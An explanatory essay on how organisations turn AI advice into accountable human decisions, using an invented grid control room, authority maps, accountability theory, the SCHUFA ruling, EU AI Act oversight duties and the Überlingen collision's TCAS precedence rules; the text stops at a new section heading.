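# Designing the translation layer between AI advice and human accountability

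## AI advice, authority and accountability: the basic ideas

Many organisations now use AI systems to produce warnings, forecasts and recommendations but leave the decisions to people. A translation layer is the set of interfaces, rules and records that turn an AI system's output into something a named person can decide on and answer for. It includes the message on the screen, who may act on it, whose approval they need and what the organisation stores afterwards. The need for this layer is clearest in operations centres, rooms where staff monitor a live system and direct action, because they must decide quickly and their mistakes can do harm.

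In an invented example, an AI system in the control room of a regional electricity network warns that line A would carry 104% of its limit if line B failed. Nothing is overloaded yet, but grid operators try to run a network so that it survives the loss of any one line, and the warning means that this margin has gone. The system offers three options: reroute power by switching at a substation, pay generators 9,000 euros to shift 60 MW for an hour, or wait.

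The list of options does not settle who must decide. The company's rules might let the operator on shift order the switching but reserve paid changes in generation for the shift supervisor. If the operator waits and line B fails, cutting power to part of a city, she will have to explain at the inquiry what she knew, which options were open to her and why waiting looked better. She can do that only if the screen showed her the relevant facts, the rules gave her a real choice and someone kept a record.

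### Five terms

Everyday speech runs several of these words together. In an organisation they can attach to different people.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented control room |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory output | A score, alert, option or recommendation that has no effect until a person or another system acts on it | The 104% warning and the three options |
| Authority | The recognised right to make a decision or give an instruction | The operator for switching, the supervisor for the 9,000 euros |
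| Responsibility | The duty to do a task properly, or to see that others do | The engineer who keeps the limit of line A up to date |
| Accountability | The obligation to explain and justify a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences | The operator before an internal inquiry, the head of operations before the regulator |
| Legal liability | A duty in law to pay compensation or bear a penalty | The network company, if customers sue |

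Real control rooms already separate advice from instruction. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2015) approved a definition of an "Operating Instruction" as a command to change or preserve the state of a piece of equipment, given by staff responsible for running the grid in real time. Discussing general information or possible options does not count. The AI's three options therefore remain discussion until the operator orders the switching.

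Authority is also different from trust. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that staff may have to follow a recommendation they distrust, or may trust one without accepting that it should bind them. They give the hypothetical example of an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and staff must justify any departure from them. The same software has far more influence over what people do in the second arrangement.

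A person can also be accountable for a decision without having the authority to make it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they use. The clinicians made the final decision and answered for it, but the bank staff had to pass on loan approvals and refusals that an automated system had generated. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an accountability-authority asymmetry. Their interviews are evidence that it happens, but 16 are too few to establish how often.

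A company can be liable for what an AI system says, even if the system takes no action. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses the case of Air Canada, which bore full liability for what its chatbot told a customer, although the chatbot carried out no transaction.

### Accountability as a relation

Writing on AI usually takes its definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

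This happens in stages. The operator first tells the inquiry what she did, for example that she saw the warning at 14:10 and chose to wait. The inquiry then questions her about her reasons. Finally it judges her conduct, which may lead to anything from a reprimand to praise. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because otherwise being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. But he prefers the softer word "consequences", because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective.

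For a designer, this means that transparency is not enough. A company could publish every warning its AI ever issued and still escape accountability if no particular body had the right to question anyone about them. A designer also has to deal with what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, which is that one actor often faces several forums, each with its own criteria. A regulator will ask the operator about safety margins while an auditor asks about the 9,000 euros, so a record written for only one of them will be of little use to the other.

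An AI system cannot take the actor's place in this relation. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI and argues that AI systems lack the capacities accountability requires, and that better engineering will not change this. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, but it has no job or professional standing to lose. Any consequences will fall on people and organisations.

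### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

Matthias starts from the view that a person is responsible for an action only if she has control over it, which means that she knows the particular facts, can freely form a decision and can choose from a suitable set of alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so no manual can specify its behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half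 an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else had enough control over the lift either, so on the traditional criteria nobody is responsible for the loss.

Critics reply that the gap does not exist or does not matter. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" and argues that designers are accountable for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting where they install it, and operators for checking its output. The dispute is still open. Da Silva's survey of the philosophical literature, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), finds some scholars trying to fill such gaps and others denying that they exist.

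Matthias mentions a way to avoid the responsibility gap when AI only gives advice, although he rejects it. In his example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, a human expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but the system was meant for places without such an expert. A control room does have an expert, so the gap need not arise there, provided that the expert really has control. The deflationist answer seems incomplete here, because telling operators that checking is their duty does not give them the data or the time to check. Whichever side is right, a good test of a design is whether it meets Matthias's conditions by giving the operator the facts, the freedom to decide and more than one real alternative.

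Passing the test would not close every kind of gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four kinds, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Good records help most with the two accountability gaps, because they let people explain what happened, but they cannot make someone who did nothing wrong culpable.

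### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also get lost when everyone had control over their own part of a decision. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. AI increases the number of people involved. In the control room, a supplier trained the model, an engineer entered the limit for line A, a manager approved the purchase and an operator chose to wait. If the power fails, each of them can blame the others.

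Thompson preferred to assess each person's responsibility by asking whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. He thought that two familiar alternatives, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone, distort the notion of responsibility.

Courts often hold the organisation responsible rather than individuals because, as Bovens observes, this spares them the work of identifying who was involved. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that organisations should face sanctions. But he objects to holding only organisations responsible, since individual members will suffer many of the consequences anyway and individual officials will have to carry out any reform.

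He also argues that the problem is less hopeless than it sounds. There may be no individual who caused the environmental harm of a massive oil spill, but we may be able to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, "who last checked the limit for line A?" is a better question than "who caused the blackout?" But even after we add up all the blame that individuals could reasonably bear, the damage from a large failure can exceed it.

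Thompson proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility for that remainder. The organisation names people in advance to monitor its structure and repair defects, and they answer for failing to do so. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precise duties. He bases the proposal on three American disasters and their official investigations, and does not compare organisations that tried the remedy with others that did not. Still, the logic fits AI advice well. An operator with a warning in front of her cannot fix a limit that someone entered wrongly last spring, but a named engineer could have fixed it earlier.

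### What a translation layer contains

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that regulating the firm helps but is not enough to ensure accountability. Liability gives an organisation reason to take care, but it affects what an AI system does only through the organisation's choices about deployment. Accountability therefore has to be built into the deployment before anything happens, because otherwise it comes mainly after the damage is done.

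A translation layer connects AI advice to the people accountable for decisions. It includes an authority map, a table showing who recommends, approves, acts, may stop the action and answers for each decision. Precedence rules set out which instruction to follow when two conflict. The layer also defines the thresholds for warnings, the form of the message, the steps for approval and the routes for escalating a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Where an AI can act as well as advise, the layer limits its actions. It also includes records of what the AI advised, what the person knew and decided, and why, along with tests of the whole arrangement.

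Information passes through the layer in both directions. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of systems that pair physical equipment with a live computer model, describes both. Operators receive predictions, uncertainty and recommendations, which they evaluate and revise. Human knowledge and preferences go back to the system as objectives, constraints or candidate actions. In the control room, the operator may know that a repair crew is working at the substation. If she can enter that fact, the AI stops proposing to switch there, but if she can only click "reject", the same unsafe option may come back ten minutes later.

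"Translation layer" is not a settled term. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) covers much of the same ground under the name "accountability assets", which include logs, permission structures, review routines, escalation roles and sign-off rights. The research is also spread across fields that seldom share a vocabulary. Human factors specialists study displays and attention, lawyers study liability, organisation scholars study roles and routines, and computer scientists study uncertainty and logging. A designer who searches under one name will therefore miss most of the evidence.

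An accountability arrangement can have all its parts and still not work. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability architecture for applications built on language models, warns that a governance committee may meet without any record that it has ever changed a deployment decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which each commitment must connect to an identifiable authority, reasons that others can inspect, an effective power to intervene and a forum entitled to demand an account. A signature alone meets at most the first of these four conditions.

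### Ambiguous authority

Authority is ambiguous when the people involved cannot tell whose decision counts, or when the official answer does not match what happens in practice. This happens in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

Authority is contested when two parties each think the decision is theirs. The supervisor buys the 60 MW while the operator, who believes the choice is hers, orders the switching. Either step might be safe alone, but nobody has checked whether they are safe together. An AI that can act on its own adds another possible decision-maker. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) holds that a person and an AI that can each decide and act independently need two-way communication about who is doing what, when and how. Machines that only advise can cause the same problem. Before the Überlingen air collision of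 2002, a controller and an on-board warning system gave one crew opposite instructions.

Authority is vacant when nobody thinks the decision is theirs. The operator assumes that anything involving 9,000 euros is for the supervisor to decide, the supervisor assumes that the operator is handling a routine alert, and nobody acts. Waiting was one of the three options, so the company has in effect chosen it without anyone making the decision. A recommendation can also take effect without anyone deciding to adopt it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI's recommendation becomes the starting point and that his team usually goes along with it unless someone has a very strong reason to object.

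Authority is nominal when the person who formally decides cannot do so in practice. For example, the rules may name an operator as the decision-maker when she has only ninety seconds and a screen showing one option and a "confirm" button. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied a version of this situation in the laboratory. Participants oversaw a delivery drone with six possible actions on the screen, and a simulated AI greyed out any it marked as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one selectable. Restricting the options can make the outcome safer, but it can also undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer. Authority can also become nominal when a system influences the operator's judgment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that a system can shift her attention and confidence while her formal authority stays intact.

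Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is responsible on paper but has no actual authority to intervene. Of the twenty themes in their study, this one has the fewest supporting passages, with three from the literature and three from 27 expert interviews. They warn that such counts do not measure how common a problem is. The pattern still matters because the person without authority can be blamed for the failure, an effect Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

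Contested authority needs a rule for whose decision takes precedence, and vacant authority needs a named person to decide. Nominal authority is harder to fix because the person already has the title but lacks the time, information or power to refuse the advice. When it is unclear who should decide, organisations often add a signature line. This fills the vacancy on paper, but if the signer cannot check the advice, their authority is only nominal.

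## Mapping who decides, who acts and who answers

The authority map comes early in the design because nobody can write a useful warning or approval step without knowing who will decide. It has one row for each decision and one column for each role.

### Listing the decisions

Job descriptions are too general to build the map from, although most organisations already have them. The operator's may make her responsible for the secure running of the network without settling whether she is allowed to turn down a 9,000-euro purchase that the AI recommends. If the company lists decisions instead, it has to answer that question. The list also covers choices that appear in nobody's job description, such as waiting.

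Four people in the invented control room have a part in the AI's three options. The desk operator watches the network and can switch equipment remotely. The shift supervisor runs the room and controls spending. The field engineer looks after the substation and keeps line A's limit up to date. The AI support engineer keeps the warning system running and supplies it with data. Suppose the company fills in a first map from its existing rules and habits.

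| Decision | Recommends | Approves | Acts | May stop it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at the substation | AI system | Desk operator or shift supervisor | Desk operator | Field engineer | Desk operator |
| Pay 9,000 euros to shift 60 MW | AI system | Shift supervisor | Desk operator | Shift supervisor | Desk operator |
| Wait | AI system | | | | Desk operator |

The empty cells are the easiest fault to see. Nobody has the authority to decide to wait, but the operator will have to answer for waiting. The company should treat waiting like any other decision and give it an approver and a time limit.

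The "or" in the first row assigns a decision to two parties without making clear which of them decides, so both may claim the authority or neither may use it. Some decisions are shared deliberately. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires at least two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, and to agree, before anyone acts on them.

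The purchase row is wrong because the operator answers for a purchase that she can neither approve nor stop. The row has no gaps or double entries, so a designer has to compare the last column with the others to find this kind of fault.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. An earlier argument about these ideas, from research on highly automated cars, can be used to test each row of the map.

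In that argument, ability means having the skill and the means to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. The means include time, tools and staff. Control means actually influencing events. Responsibility covers both the duty that someone takes on beforehand and the praise or blame afterwards, so it includes what the map calls answering for the result. People should be responsible for no more than they have authority over, and should have authority over no more than they are able to control:

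responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Breaking the first part of the rule unfairly blames someone for a choice that was not theirs. Breaking the second part is unwise because it leaves someone with a power they cannot use properly. The reverse is usually harmless. For example, the AI support engineer might be able to work the switches without being allowed to, and that is not a fault in the map.

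Even a person with enough ability and authority has to know that a decision is hers before she can act on it. There is a control deficit when no one claims authority over a decision, and a control surplus when more than one person does. Both can happen even when the written map is correct, if the people on shift remember it differently.

Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European project on automated driving, the car could take over in an emergency when the driver had no time to react. The law at the time required that drivers could always override the car, so the driver kept that power even though she was by then unable to control the car. The rule is also a design principle rather than an experimental finding. The project tested how well drivers understood handovers of control, but not whether organisations that match responsibility to authority have fewer accidents.

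*AI in aviation* (2026), a World Economic Forum commentary by Eding Yi, makes a similar argument about air taxis, that a system may be capable of making a decision without having permission to make it. Yi also asks who defined the system's priorities, who approved them and who could change them. Those decisions are made long before any warning appears, and they need their own rows.

Applied to the first map, the test changes all three rows:

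- **Switching:** The operator has the authority and can work the switches from her desk. But she can only decide well if she knows whether a repair crew is in the substation. The company therefore gives her access to the crew schedule and lets the field engineer stop the switching if anyone is at risk.
- **The purchase:** The supervisor approves the spending, so the supervisor should answer for it. The operator answers only for passing on the request promptly and placing the order correctly. The supervisor must also be reachable. If he is out of the building, his authority exceeds his ability, and a named deputy should take over.
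- **Waiting:** The operator can safely wait only while she still has time to do something else. The company lets her wait for ten minutes, after which she must decide again or pass the case to the supervisor.

The revised map also has two rows for decisions about the AI system itself.

| Decision | Recommends | Approves | Acts | May stop it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at the substation | AI system | Desk operator | Desk operator | Field engineer, if a crew is at risk | Desk operator |
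| Pay 9,000 euros to shift 60 MW for an hour | AI system, then desk operator | Shift supervisor | Desk operator | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor |
| Wait for up to ten minutes | AI system | Desk operator | Desk operator, who watches both lines | Shift supervisor | Desk operator |
| Change the limit of line A | AI support engineer, on finding a mismatch | Field engineer | AI support engineer | Shift supervisor | Field engineer |
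| Take the AI system out of service | AI support engineer | Shift supervisor | AI support engineer | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor |

The AI system appears only under "recommends". It could appear under "acts" if the company let it operate the switches, but never in the last column, because it cannot be accountable. The last column should ideally also name the body that can demand an account, such as the internal inquiry or the regulator.

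Each person answers for their own row. If the screen showed an out-of-date limit, the field engineer answers for the limit, and the operator answers for what she did with it.

### Authority in electricity and air traffic control

Real grid operators are already considering AI advice of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision support systems that can give its control room staff recommendations in real time.

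North American reliability rules set out who has the authority to turn such advice into an instruction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and one of them, TOP-001, covers transmission operators, the organisations that run parts of the high-voltage grid. A transmission operator must keep its area reliable by acting itself or issuing operating instructions. Generator operators and certain others must comply unless they physically cannot or complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. In that case they must tell the transmission operator. Generator operators therefore belong in the map's "may stop it" column, but only on these grounds, which do not include cost.

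TOP-001 also requires the organisation to give its control room operators authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and assessment tools. An AI that warns of overloads would plausibly count as such a tool, so the invented map has the supervisor, not the support engineer, decide whether to take it out of service. But most of these duties fall on organisations, so each company still needs its own map to specify which person on shift gives the instruction.

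*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and applies it to four cases. One is air traffic control, which divides authority between people in the same room. In this case, AI predicts aircraft paths and recommends ways to avoid collisions. Front-line controllers and their supervisors may override or ignore a recommendation in their sector, disable a malfunctioning system, reallocate work and escalate a problem to technical staff. Controllers are responsible for preventing incidents in their own sector and at its boundaries, while supervisors look for conflicts across sectors and spread the traffic evenly.

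Other people oversee the system over a longer period. Experienced controllers and safety engineers look for repeated errors, and developers retrain the models. Compliance staff can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system. An electricity company could adopt this arrangement because it separates the power to reject one warning from the power to change the software that produces every warning.

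The example also shows how easily two people can be assigned the same decision. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between the controller and the supervisor as a way for oversight to fail. Yet in one place they let both disable a malfunctioning system, and in another they say that supervisors decide whether to switch systems on or off. A controller who saw the AI failing would need to know whether they could disable it. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two official overseers. These worked examples suggest that writing roles down can expose such problems, but they are not field trials and do not show whether it prevents harm.

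### Assistant, arbiter and manager

A map can also be wrong about the AI's role, for example by listing it under "recommends" when in practice it decides. Drawing on 16 interviews, Lee and colleagues describe three roles an AI system can take, and workers needed something different in each.

**Assistant.** Two radiologists and four other physicians used AI that flagged findings or suggested diagnoses, but made the final decision themselves. They mainly needed help checking the AI's output. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when poor scan quality limited its ability to find a bleed. Several wanted to see which alternatives it had considered. Experts preferred a brief signal, while trainees needed fuller reasons they could learn from.

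**Arbiter.** The five bank workers had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers, so they needed reasons they could pass on, including what a customer might change to get a different result. They also wanted a way to correct the system when it failed to account for context, such as a natural disaster that had caused someone's bankruptcy.

**Manager.** The other five were two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. They were expected to follow the AI's output. The recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". These workers needed to see the criteria behind the system's choices and to challenge patterns over time. One crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar, and an explanation of a single shift could not answer that. The workers also missed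 the conversations with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced.

An AI that acts as an arbiter belongs in the "approves" column. The bank worker's row then fails the test, because she answers for a decision she cannot change. An AI that acts as a manager is harder to detect, because a person still formally approves each decision. A designer can check for this by asking what happens when someone ignores the advice. If the operator has to write a justification when she rejects the AI's preferred option, but not when she accepts it, the AI has moved some way from assistant towards manager.

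Each role in the study came mainly from one sector, so the study cannot show that the role itself causes the needs. The bank workers, for example, may have needed explanations for customers because they work in banking, whatever the role of the AI. The three roles are still useful categories for checking a map.

### When the law treats advice as a decision

Courts can also look past the label an organisation gives its AI. *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, concerned a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

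The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This sets three conditions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness.
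2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have lost part of their protection. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the logic of the score because it had not made the decision. The bank would have been the only party answerable for the decision, but it could not have explained the score's logic because it generally does not have that information.

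Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Court left it to the German court to check whether German law authorised the scoring.

The first step is arguably the weakest. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the score. The same score could therefore be only advice for a lender who gives it little weight. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so an organisation has to find out what people do with its output. Counting how often they follow it is a start, but careful experts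 will also agree with good advice most of the time, so it helps to know whether they looked at anything else. US rules on clinical software similarly consider whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

The ruling matters for organisations that score borrowers, job applicants or tenants and leave the final step to someone else. It does not apply to the warning about line A, because that warning is not a decision about a person.

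### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems in high-risk uses, which can include systems that only make recommendations. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

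The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the instructions for use, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The oversight wording is close to the test for the map, since competence, training and support are all parts of ability. The Act does not require an authority map, but a company that has one can show whom it chose and what that person may do.

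Whether these duties would cover the invented control room depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined the term when it amended the Act in July 2026. The new definition excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, but includes a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its supplier describes it as user assistance.

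A tool that only searched for cheaper generation would probably fall outside the definition. The system in the example warns of an overload that could cut power to part of a city, so the company should expect the duties to apply. The supplier could argue that a failure of the AI would endanger nobody because ordinary alarms would catch the overload anyway, but that would be hard to sustain once operators relied on the AI and had stopped checking those alarms.

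The July amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the uses this date covers. For AI embedded in regulated products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate these systems.

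## Setting a rule for conflicting instructions

An authority map gives each decision one owner, but that person can still receive two conflicting instructions at once. The AI may recommend switching at the substation while the shift supervisor tells the operator to wait. A precedence rule, set in advance, determines which instruction the operator follows. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, partly because their crews had learned different rules for such conflicts, and all 71 people on board died.

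### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev TU154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and the control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* how a late flight into a regional airport kept him moving between two radar monitors ten feet apart. Maintenance work had also disabled the telephones and the visual alert for conflicts between aircraft.

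The BFU, the German accident investigator, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. The times below are in UTC and come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warning: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS warning: "traffic, traffic" | |
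| 21:34:49 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend. TCAS advisory: "climb, climb" | TCAS advisory: "descend, descend" | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". Instructor: "He is guiding us down" | Pilot has started to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | Instructor acknowledges the repeated order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" | |
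| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Busy at the other monitor |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb". Copilot: "It says 'climb'!" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Five men sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor, who was in command, was supervising the pilot at the controls. The copilot who twice pointed out the advisory had no official role on the flight. His first remark may have had some effect, because at 21:35:02 the pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his order, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

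### How TCAS works

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that send out identity and altitude, and recalculates the time until closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for another aircraft, when less than 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to change or limit their climb or descent.

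*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains how the system selects this instruction. To choose a direction, the system projects what would happen if the aircraft made a standard climb or a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates steadily. It then projects the particular manoeuvres available in that direction, such as levelling off or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Other rules can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

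When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The Tupolev's advisory was therefore paired with the Boeing's, which the Boeing's crew were already following. The controller's order might also have separated the aircraft, but only if the Boeing had stayed level.

The collision came 36 seconds after the advisories, which by a rough calculation was enough time to avoid it. A pilot who took five seconds to react and three more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute would have had 28 seconds left, enough to climb 700 feet. With the Boeing descending at the same rate, the two aircraft would have passed about 1,400 feet apart. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) also concludes that they would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS.

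The controller could not see any of this. The equipment could send each advisory to the ground automatically, but nobody had yet activated that link, so he depended on the pilots to report by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, when he was dealing with the other flight on another channel. The Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. When he repeated his order, he did not know that either aircraft had received an advisory.

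### Contradictory manuals

Each crew could find support for what it did, because the documents on TCAS disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

- One text from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, described TCAS as an aid and left the choice of action to the captain's "best judgement". Another said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory.
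- The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which suggests that controllers come first. The same guide required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance, the route and height that a controller has approved.
- The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and obedience to controllers as "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions. Elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory.
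- The Boeing operator's manual told crews to follow an advisory at once and never to manoeuvre against it, unless they had positively identified the other aircraft and were sure that they did not need to deviate.

The Tupolev's crew could not obey both parts of their own manual. The European aviation authorities had already given operators a clear rule in 1998, which was that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller gave a conflicting instruction. But a rule about which instruction takes precedence protects people only if everyone whose actions affect one another has learned the same rule.

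Training made the difference larger. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. Most of the Tupolev's crew had passed a course and a test on TCAS but had no simulator training, and their airline said its pilots had never experienced a real TCAS event.

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and ordered the descent when it could no longer ensure the required separation. The Tupolev's crew followed that order and kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb.

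It also named three systemic causes. The aviation world had not integrated TCAS properly, and the rules for using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air navigation company had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation through the night. Its management had also tolerated for years that one controller rested while the other worked alone.

In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) thought the investigators should have paid more attention to the maintenance work. Their report gave little guidance on how to assess the risks before taking essential aids away from a controller. A better precedence rule could have prevented the collision, but it would not have changed the staffing or the telephones.

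### The present rule as a protocol

The European rule SERA.11014 now gives a clear order of precedence. It uses the term ACAS, the general name for systems such as TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the British version as a sequence of steps.

| Stage | Pilot | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Follows it immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Never manoeuvres in the opposite direction | Ceases to be responsible for separation once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the advisory |
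| Report | Reports the deviation as soon as workload permits | Stops trying to change the flight path |
| End of conflict | Reports "clear of conflict" and promptly returns to the clearance | May direct the aircraft again |
| Return of responsibility | Reports that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or is doing so | Acknowledges the report. If the aircraft is still returning, also issues a new clearance, which the crew must acknowledge |

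The first step works even if the controller knows nothing about the advisory, because the person who receives both instructions can apply it alone. At Überlingen, the rule would not have stopped the controller from repeating his order, since no pilot had yet reported an advisory, but it would have required the Tupolev's crew to climb despite it.

A controller may still direct an aircraft for a few seconds without knowing that its separation is no longer his or her job. The controller loses that responsibility when the aircraft leaves its clearance, but has to stop giving instructions only when the pilot reports. An automatic message would shorten the interval between the two, and the BFU recommended one.

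The rule also specifies when the controller's responsibility ends, but not who takes it over. Pilots must follow their own advisories, but they cannot manage the traffic around them. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, an assessment by the legal services of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and DFS, the German air traffic control company, examines nearly identical wording in the ICAO procedures. It argues that "responsible" has a legal meaning here. On its reading, controllers owe a duty because pilots rely on them, so they should not be liable for separation while a pilot is relying on TCAS instead.

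The lawyers found it harder to say which aircraft the exemption covers. The wording extends to any aircraft "affected as a direct consequence" of the manoeuvre. An aircraft that has received no advisory but now has another climbing towards it could therefore be covered, and would lose the controller's service just when it needed help. The lawyers proposed limiting the exemption to aircraft with their own advisories. They also suggested that the exemption might begin when the controller is "informed" of an advisory, which would cover automatic messages as well as radio reports.

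The procedure for returning responsibility is the part other organisations could copy most easily. When the danger passes, responsibility returns only after one person reports and the other acknowledges, so both know who is in charge again.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

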